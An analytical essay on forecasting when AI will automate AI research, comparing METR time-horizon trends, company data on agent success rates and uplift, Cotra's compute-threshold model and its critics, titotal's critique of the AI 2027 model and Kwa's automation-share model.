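The forecasters had last run their model less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of simulations reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least 1.5.

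To revise the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its ranges of inputs but discarded simulations that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November. They all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, based on the remaining simulations and simple extensions of recent trends.

Filtering treats the 1.7 speed-up as known, but a cautious forecaster would allow for measurement error. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and METR's findings are five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 20:96, which is still a probability of only about 17%. If the findings are 20 times as likely, the probability rises to about 45%. Most of the evidence needed to assess the strength of METR's case remains redacted, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment.

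Another way to accept the 1.7 is to conclude that the model gave it too low a probability. Lifland and colleagues considered both different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

The simulations that pass the filter may also match the current speed-up for the wrong reason. In the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of an ordinary researcher at the company by September 2026. METR's November tests give little support for this, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is only one task, and so a narrow test of taste, but AI might be speeding up research mainly through coding and running experiments. A model that attributed more of the speed-up to that work and less to taste could match the current speed-up and still give a later date for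 replacing researchers.

The assessment affects the two kinds of forecast differently. In a compute-threshold forecast, it can raise the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute is six orders of magnitude below the threshold and grows tenfold a year, it will reach the threshold in six years. If AI permanently made that growth 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait would fall to about three and a half years. This calculation assumes that each benchmark point corresponds to the same proportional gain in effective compute, and it leaves out any further acceleration.

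Updating a horizon-based forecast requires evidence that horizons are growing faster too. Todd found that METR's horizons correlate well with Anthropic's capability index. If that relationship held, doubling the index's rate of growth would halve the horizons' doubling time. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is only a little shorter than the 4.3 months that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023. But METR's chart covers public models from many developers, and a recent change would only slightly affect a line fitted across several years.

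### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that forecasters should stop relying on benchmark tasks now that companies publish data on real work. METR has not measured every new model, so he estimates each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, these estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents complete at work and 41 times as long as those Google's agents complete. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

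A separate comparison uses the best models available on 1 September. Naam's conversion gives them an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of the real-work horizon for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, about 9 minutes.

The conversion is uncertain for strong models. A similar one that Todd used for Claude Mythos gave a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite at the time. The other half of Naam's comparison is better supported by company data, though OpenAI's September report gives success rates for tasks of different lengths rather than a single horizon.

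OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes using an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI published newer figures in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). The first two rows below show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows come from fitting METR's curve to those two points, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

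| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. They support his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and left the 80% horizon almost unchanged.

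OpenAI warns that these figures don't isolate changes in ability, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The success rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. Success also varies by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

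### Replies to the discount

Naam's comparison may partly reflect a difference in whose working time is used. METR times newcomers to a project, and in one small experiment newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced employee would take, that difference could explain a large part of the factor of 33.

Another objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible, because researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do or leave out information the agent needs. METR tries to remove such tasks. If 15% of real tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, this makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much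 less sensitive to impossible tasks.

Some forecasters had also already allowed for a large gap between METR's scale and real work. In April 2025, Lifland converted six months of company work into ten years on METR's scale, a discount of 20, which is not far from Naam's 33. Kokotajlo requires only one year on that scale, or about 60 hours of real work when divided by 33. Naam's figure should therefore worry him unless he thinks agents that can reliably do a week and a half of work could replace a company's programmers.

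If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it amounts to five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November pace. A slower trend on real work would matter more. Agents need almost 12 doublings to get from the 16-minute horizon in the table to six months of work, or 1,000 hours. That would take about 43 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 59 months at five. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it did between March and October, it would take far longer, but seven months of data with changing assignments can't establish such a trend.

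Critics also told Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. His data can't rule this out, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. He considers this omission irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. METR's lower estimate for all developers could mean that Anthropic is ahead, or that METR made a mistake in measuring Anthropic's earlier progress.

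Google DeepMind's experience is harder to explain by the choice of tasks. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

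METR used the same kind of evidence, an internal index, for Anthropic, so the two results together suggest either a real difference between the companies or a difference in how they measure progress. DeepMind's position may also have changed since. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

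The disagreement about METR's tasks also affects compute-threshold forecasts that include automation, because forecasters have to estimate how much research AI already does. The share of assigned tasks that agents complete probably overestimates this, since researchers don't assign them everything. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI also noted that the work AI can't do will take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress more.

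One result in OpenAI's November report comes close to the definition of the Automated Coder, which would have to be worth all of a company's human software engineers. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical and covered research teams, not only programmers, but repeating it every few months would track progress toward that milestone without estimating how long a task takes.

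## Whether compute models only return their authors' assumptions

Critics of compute-threshold forecasts argue that the dates mostly repeat what the forecaster believed at the start. No data establish how much computation is required, so a forecaster has to spread their belief over many orders of magnitude. The forecaster then uses trends in chips, spending and algorithms to convert each possible requirement into a year. The resulting forecast shows prior dominance, meaning that it depends mainly on the forecaster's initial judgment and little on anything measured.

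Two other complaints sound similar: that brains and evolution are the wrong kind of evidence, and that researchers will find a new approach that makes any figure based on today's methods irrelevant. Answering one complaint does not answer the others. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, for example, replaced biology with scaling laws, but a single guess about human judges could still change its compute requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude.

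### How much of the forecast is the prior

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* comes closest to stating the full objection. Cotra's distribution spreads probability from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, while she forecasts hardware prices, algorithms and spending as single numbers. Before 2020, the commenter had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did little to narrow that range.

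In one respect Cotra's method does only return Cotra's assumptions, because the probability for each year is the share of her distribution that developers can afford by then. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist varied how much cheaper computation would get. The model gives a 78% chance by 2100 with Cotra's own price assumption, 52% if prices fall only about 860-fold, and 34% if they never fall again. The 860-fold fall, about three orders of magnitude, therefore adds 18 percentage points, or roughly six per order of magnitude. Those six points come from Cotra's prior and could not have come from data on chip prices.

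Superforecasters' answers also support this. When Hadshar put their forecasts of spending and hardware into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the superforecasters gave 3.8% when asked directly. Much of that ninefold gap probably comes from the compute requirement, which Hadshar had to take from Cotra.

Sarma and colleagues extend the objection to Davidson's model. They write that its assumptions about how fast and how far AI can automate research are just as uncertain and "dominate the output". They also point out that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

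Some of Davidson's assumptions are hard to notice. His code calculates the compute needed for partial automation from the AGI requirement and the gap between AGI and AI that can automate 20% of tasks. A forecaster who thinks the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought might raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP while leaving the 20% requirement at 10^32. The code would then lower the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks about twelvefold, and the surge of investment that follows early automation would come about two and a half years sooner, though the forecaster intended neither change.

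People who use these models mostly concede that the requirement is a matter of judgment. Davidson and Kokotajlo call it the most subjective factor in the framework. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, agrees in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful. He has argued that if the trends hold, developers will start this century with too little computation to run a brain-sized model and end it with enough to meet even quite conservative estimates of the requirement. The commenter on Cotra's draft replied that this depends on an optimistic hardware forecast. Cotra forecast that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, but over the previous decade it had taken about 3.5 years to halve.

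Cotra had some evidence for both ends of her distribution, because past training runs had not used enough compute and evolution had. She used several estimates in between because she had no good reason to rely on only one. Critics attack this distribution more than her other inputs, but she considered her forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending "much more tentative and unstable" and gave readers a spreadsheet for entering their own.

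### Wrong evidence and new methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) makes all three complaints in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. In his account, the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, what researchers know about building minds, and the computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the computing power available, but he says we know almost nothing about the amount needed, which he calls a "latent background parameter". He doesn't think it helps to estimate such a number in five ways and put wide intervals around each, though a forecaster who spreads enough bets may be right by coincidence.

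He also suspected that the inputs were loose enough for the answer to end up wherever sounded reasonable. According to a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, thirty years after it was written. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to say 15 to 25 years regardless of when they are asked.

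Cotra's inputs left room for such a drift. If the measured 16-month halving time for algorithmic requirements had held for 20 years, the compute needed would have fallen about 33,000-fold. Cotra instead chose a range that includes a three-year halving time, which would reduce it about 100-fold, a difference of two and a half orders of magnitude. Nothing suggests that she chose that range to reach a particular date. Davidson's version of the model now gives dates in the early 2030s with updated inputs, so the model's structure doesn't force a thirty-year wait.

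Yudkowsky's objection to forecasting from biology applies however wide the distribution is. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems informative only because people understand that difference less well. If he is right, a precise estimate of the brain's computation would be no more useful than a vague one.

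He argued that new methods will probably take researchers to AGI by a different route from the one Cotra imagined, rather than make hers more efficient, because researchers look for the route that takes the fewest resources. In 2006, they could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Yet if better algorithms only divided the compute requirement by a steady factor, he said, the methods of that year should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo used.

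So far no new method has made the old measurements useless. Astral Codex Ten finds that scaling laws have mostly held since 2020, with one important change around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there replied that the change gave about two years of progress almost for free, but that longer answers soon cost more than hiring people. The change probably fits Cotra's framework better than Yudkowsky's objection, since developers still get better models by using more computation. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-style models would level off not far beyond GPT-3 looks wrong,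 although much of the progress since has come from reinforcement learning.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky can't consistently argue both that biological estimates reveal nothing about the date and that they show Cotra's date is too late. He settles on two separate claims, that the estimates provide very little information about the date and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 article by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not altogether seriously. Events since then have favoured Yudkowsky's earlier date, but that doesn't show that the biological estimates were uninformative.

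### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. Raising the requirement tenfold then delays the date by

1 / log₁₀(*g*) years

A tenfold increase in compute takes 1.8 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and about one year at the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. A prior can therefore cover many orders of magnitude without covering many decades. For example, the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 12.6 years at the slower rate and 6.8 at the faster one.

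If a forecaster were uncertain only about the effective horizon length, and spread their belief about it evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 32 years, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 orders of magnitude. That equals 4.7 years of growth at the slower rate and 2.5 years at the faster one.

Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. This is hard to reproduce with steady growth, because a 20-year shift would require the estimates to change by about 11 orders of magnitude at the slower growth rate and about 21 at the faster one.

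Their claim is stronger for Cotra's original model, in which growth slows once spending nears its cap. Progress then comes almost entirely from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chip prices halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years, effective compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year, so each order of magnitude takes 4.5 years. Even at that rate, a 20-year shift in the forecast requires a change of more than four orders of magnitude, which isn't modest.

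The growth rate of compute can matter as much as a very large disagreement about the requirement. Cotra's median requirement was about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. Compute would reach that level in 21.6 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or in 11.7 years if it grew 10.7-fold. A forecaster who kept the slower rate would have to cut the requirement more than 300,000-fold to shorten the forecast by the same ten years.

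So the central date does not mostly restate the prior. The spread around it does, because Cotra fixed everything else. The prior also matters a great deal to anyone asking about the next year or two. Near the middle of the distribution,

chance per year ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

With six percentage points per order of magnitude, this is about 3% a year at the slower growth rate and 6% at the faster one. The growth rate can be measured, but the six-point figure is still a judgment.

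### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast on Astral Codex Ten and argued that the strange anchors had hardly mattered. The highest and lowest cancel out, he argued, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the date. The median of that hypothesis does fall within about half an order of magnitude of the whole mixture's, a difference of less than a year at 3.6-fold annual growth. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which researchers could measure.

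nostalgebraist had come close to identifying this. The main argument of that critique was that the whole model depended on Moore's law, here meaning that computation keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate. Astral Codex Ten replies that this was one background assumption among many, and that developers seem likely to reach AGI before the trend breaks down. But nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the results also depended on how far readers trusted Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The general complaint, that an elaborate model can hinge on one or two rough guesses, was right.

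The same article quotes a related criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated the halving time of compute prices and the efficiency of algorithms as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

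Suppose, for example, that the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 20 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2020. If the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, it will be 5.6 orders of magnitude larger by 2030, which is enough in 10% of cases. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it will be 10.3 orders of magnitude larger, which is enough in 39%. A forecaster who considered the two growth rates equally likely would put the probability for 2030 at about 25%, without changing the prior over the requirement. Cotra's model assigned a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

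The commenter on Cotra's draft had also wanted ranges for these inputs, but expected them to make the forecast both later and wider, because hardware progress seemed to be slowing. A reader replied that wider ranges should also raise the probability of AGI by 2030. Effective compute then grew much faster than Cotra had assumed. The problem here was that Cotra left out her uncertainty about the trends, not that the prior outweighed the measurements.

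### Whether the averaging worked by luck

Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether Cotra's average landed near a sensible value because her method worked or because she was lucky. Her weights partly explain the result. She put 35% on each side of the medium-horizon hypothesis, so removing both sides would leave the median nearly unchanged. Removing only the larger requirements would lower it by roughly two orders of magnitude, which is three to four years of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

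*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that implausible extremes undermine a forecast even when they cancel out. In its admittedly hyperbolic example, an economist predicts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work, and another 10% that aliens arrive with advanced technology. A prime minister who learned this should stop trusting the middle of the forecast too.

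The article contrasts this with ordinary rough estimation. When someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. This works only if every guess is roughly right, but Cotra's range for the effective horizon alone covered nine orders of magnitude. Her extreme hypotheses were more reasonable than the economist's, since she used evolution's computation mainly as a very high estimate. But the article is right that cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis in the middle.

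Cotra's weighted mixture isn't obviously the right way to combine the anchors, and commenters on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* discussed several alternatives. Suppose one anchor gives 10^31 FLOP and another gives 10^38. If meeting either one is enough, the requirement is the smaller number, and if a developer has to meet both, it is the larger. If they are two noisy, equally precise estimates of the same quantity, the usual statistical method puts the answer near 10^34.5, with a narrower spread than either estimate has alone. Cotra's mixture treats them as competing hypotheses, which keeps the same centre when the weights are equal but leaves the distribution wide. Choosing among these rules is another judgment that no measurement of the brain can settle.

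AGI has not arrived, so anyone who says that the average worked is comparing it with today's expectations. Even AGI's arrival may not settle whether the average was right. The table shows what requirement, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, different arrival dates would imply. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year. One column uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is behind the 10.7-fold figure, and the other uses its later best guess of tenfold.

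| AGI arrives | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10^31 | 10^35 |
| End of 2031 | 10^35 | 10^42 |
| End of 2039 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Under one estimate of algorithmic progress, Cotra's median of 10^34 to 10^35 would look thousands of times too high if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, and about right if it arrived four years later. Under the other estimate, the median would look about right if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, and far too low if it arrived four years later.

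The ambiguity arises because the model uses only the ratio of the 2020 requirement to the gain from better algorithms. If a forecaster overestimates both by a factor of a million, the model gives the same date as if both were correct. Nobody will train AGI with 2020 algorithms, so even after a training run succeeds and its developer knows how many FLOP it took, forecasters will still have to estimate how many it would have taken in 2020.

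## Whether following a measured trend avoids the same objection

Critics of compute-threshold forecasts say that the dates mostly reflect the forecaster's guess about how much computation is enough to automate AI research. Horizon-based forecasts start from better data, because METR has measured the present horizon and how fast it doubles. But nobody has measured how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether successive doublings get easier. Forecasters have to estimate both, so the same objection applies to the extent that these estimates determine the date.

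### How far each input moves the date

Suppose again that agents have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, that the horizon doubles every 4 months, and that a company could do without its programmers once the horizon reached one work-year. Reaching one work-year would take ten doublings, or 40 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values | Wait in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
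| Present horizon | 2.3 times longer or shorter than measured | 35 to 45 | 10 |
| Doubling time | 3 to 4.5 months | 30 to 45 | 15 |
| Required horizon | 1 to 125 work-years | 40 to 68 | 28 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last (*d*) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 26 to 64 | 38 |

ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in human task times. The required horizon Kokotajlo adopted in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update and the one Lifland used in December 2025 are about seven doublings apart. That gap is 2.3 years at four months per doubling and 4.1 years at METR's older pace of seven months, and METR's results could support either pace.

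Measurement errors affect the forecast less than judgments about what task horizon is required and how the doubling time will change, and these judgments compound. Raising the requirement from 1 to 125 work-years adds only 7 months to the wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but more than eight years if each takes 10% more.

Expressing these judgments as effective compute makes them comparable with Cotra's. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 4-month doubling of the task horizon corresponds to a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude more effective compute an Automated Coder would need than today's best AI.

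| *d* | Required horizon of 1 work-year | Required horizon of 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 5.3 | 13.5 |

A forecaster who is sure that doublings won't get harder has a range of 3.5 orders of magnitude. That is half the gap between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses, and a small fraction of her full distribution, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. But if the forecaster takes seriously the possibility that doublings get harder, with *d* = 1.1, the range grows to more than 11 orders of magnitude, which is wider than the gap between Cotra's two medians. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic gave harder doublings a probability of 10%. Much of the precision of their method therefore depends on a belief about *d* that the data barely constrain.

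The choice of *d* can matter even more in the full AI Futures Model. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that it can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He later associated the 2049 date with *d* = 1, which is plain exponential growth and not even a pessimistic assumption. In the simple example, steady doubling to 125 work-years takes less than six years. The full model's date is much later, probably because computing power grows more slowly after about 2030 and because a more distant threshold means that AI automates less coding in the meantime. The choice of *d* matters less when the requirement is lower, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, which moved back by only five years when he switched to steady doubling.

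Measurements later replaced some of the guesses about growth in Davidson's compute-based model. Future horizon data will also help estimate *d*, but perhaps too late. With a present doubling time of 4 months, the horizons predicted by *d* = 0.9 and *d* = 1 differ by only about 30% after one year, too little for METR to detect reliably. After two years they differ by a factor of 6.5. But by then, a forecaster who chose *d* = 0.9 and a one-year horizon requirement would expect the Automated Coder in two more months.

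Choosing the required success rate is another judgment. Redwood Research published a prediction that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. A horizon of 2 work-years is 500 times as long as one of 8 hours, or about nine doublings. Someone deciding whether such an agent could replace programmers would have to know how often a company can tolerate failure and how much of its work is easy to check.

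### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the forecasting models behind AI 2027. One of the main complaints was that the choice of a superexponential curve largely determined the result before any data was used.

The measured starting horizon made the forecast look empirical but had almost no influence on its result. The forecast assumed a first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later one 10% shorter, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reached Lifland's median requirement in 37 months. If agents had started at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, it would still have reached that requirement in under 45 months.

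The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. On this view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower horizon should shift the whole curve later. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings behind, and its first doubling would take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months.

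This answers the thought experiment and also matters for realistic errors. If METR's 15-minute horizon should have been 7.5 minutes, the original method moves the date by less than a month, because the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings are very short. The shifted curve puts the extra doubling at the beginning, where it takes 5 months. The reply therefore gives the measured horizon a larger role than the 2025 code did, but it supplies no evidence for the 10%.

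titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves, with three adjustable numbers each, to METR's data. They fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves can pass through the same points and wrote that this part of the critique would have been at home on its own blog.

It defended its preferred curve with arguments about what very capable AI must eventually be like. In one of them, Lifland imagines human coders working 100 times as fast as normal. In the time an ordinary coder gets for a task, they could make 100 independent attempts. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success and the coders could recognise a success, the chance that at least one would work is

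1 − 0.984^100 ≈ 80%

These coders would have an infinite 80% horizon as long as their chance of success per attempt stayed above 1.6%, however long the task was. Lifland expects superhuman AI to be better than that. The argument reasonably supports an infinite horizon eventually, but it provides little evidence about whether doublings get easier between a day and a year, the range that matters for replacing programmers.

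Lifland relied on his intuitive estimates of difficulty for that range. His comparison of the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93, and his comparison of 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. With horizons measured in working time, a *d* of 0.7 means that quadrupling a one-year horizon is only about an eighth as hard as quadrupling a one-week horizon. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

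Going from 2 hours to 125 work-years takes 17 doublings. If the first takes 4 months, the total wait is 38 months with a *d* of 0.92 and 13 months with a *d* of 0.7. Lifland's intuition was that the curve bends more sharply at long horizons, so using 0.7 from the start would exaggerate the bend. Even so, his answers to two similar questions are consistent with a difference of up to two years. The project considers these intuitions weak evidence, but substantial compared with anything else available.

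Some of titotal's other points led to corrections. The model matched past horizons poorly when titotal ran it backwards, mostly because of the coding error that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research. After the fix, the superexponential version matched the past much better and the exponential version matched it worse. The authors admit they "got lucky" here, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

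The corrections, along with fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the authors noticed themselves, moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid both critics $500 and said that corrections of this size are normal in a young field. Its authors kept superexponential growth, and they now think they should have given it more than their original 45% and that their mistake was explaining it badly.

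titotal and Lifland also disagree about what such a model is for. titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model without strong theory or a record of matching data, and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that people can't avoid acting on some date. Someone deciding whether to spend years in law school has to assume something about how soon AI might change the profession, and Lifland would rather write that assumption down. He also thinks "extreme uncertainty" is hard to act on without numbers, since it could mean equal odds for each of the next thousand years or some weight on AI companies' own early dates.

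Lifland's defence gives a good reason to publish a model with guessed inputs, but the output still depends on those guesses. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had written that the horizon method, while serviceable, had "huge weaknesses". It named the unknown requirement and the disagreement about superexponential growth, the same two judgments that dominate the tables above.

### Kwa's model without a time horizon

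Kwa's response was to leave the time horizon out. In the research note for METR, Kwa argues that horizons are too poorly defined to settle *d*, and that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much more. The model follows the share of AI research and development that AI can do, *f*, using two equations:

*g*(*S*) = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

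In the first equation, *g*(*S*) is the growth rate of software efficiency, *S*. All the human labour, *L*, goes into tasks that AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power, *C*, speed up research, and β has the same role as in Davidson's equation.

The second equation converts effective compute, *C* × *S*, into the automated share. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how steeply the share rises around *E*. The equation has the same form as the curve METR fits to an agent's success rate. Together, the two equations form the same feedback loop as in Davidson's model.

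Kwa gives these ranges for the inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Gain in effective compute that raises the share from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
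| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the median date of 2032 depends mostly on β and the steepness of the automation curve. A β of 0.9 gives about 2034 when the other inputs vary over their ranges. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

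Without the feedback, effective compute grows 13-fold a year if software improves fivefold and computing power grows 2.6-fold. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 2.7 years at the steepest end of Kwa's range and 7.5 years at the shallowest. Starting from 25% instead of 50% adds between 8 months and 1.8 years, so measuring the present share perfectly would remove less uncertainty than measuring how quickly it rises.

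These ranges are much narrower than 2028 to 2049, partly because Kwa assumed more. The model rules out both complete automation and superexponential growth in capability. Kwa also assumed that the S-shaped curve that fits the first half of the tasks will fit the last few per cent, though those might be unusually hard. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that a considered forecast would be less certain.

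The AI Futures Model instead assumes that the automated share levels off at 105%, so the curve crosses 100% and full automation becomes possible. Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary. Reaching 100% on a curve that levels off at 105% takes about as much effective compute as reaching 95% on Kwa's curve. If the ceiling were 101%, it would take about as much as reaching 99%. At 13-fold annual growth and the middle of Kwa's range for steepness, the lower ceiling would delay full automation by about 1.8 years, but nobody can measure the ceiling before AI reaches it.

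Lifland also doubted Kwa's main claim, that uplift would give much tighter ranges than horizons. Kwa replied with a calculation. If AI made labour 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, then in the model it could do 37.5% of the tasks. If it could do at most 20% a year earlier, the ratio of tasks it could do to tasks it couldn't rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, or at least 2.4-fold. A rise that fast would be hard to reconcile with dates in the late 2040s.

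The result depends heavily on the guess about what share of the tasks AI could do at the start of 2025. If the share was 20%, the ratio rose 2.4-fold in a year, and at that rate AI can do 95% of the tasks after just under four years. If it was 30%, the ratio rose only 1.4-fold, and reaching 95% takes more than ten years. Lifland answered that forecasters have very little evidence about present uplift or its trend. The two agreed that uplift might be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026, if researchers collected better data.

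### What uplift studies have found

The best experiments so far are METR's. In its study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

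Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include no change in time, so AI may have made no difference.

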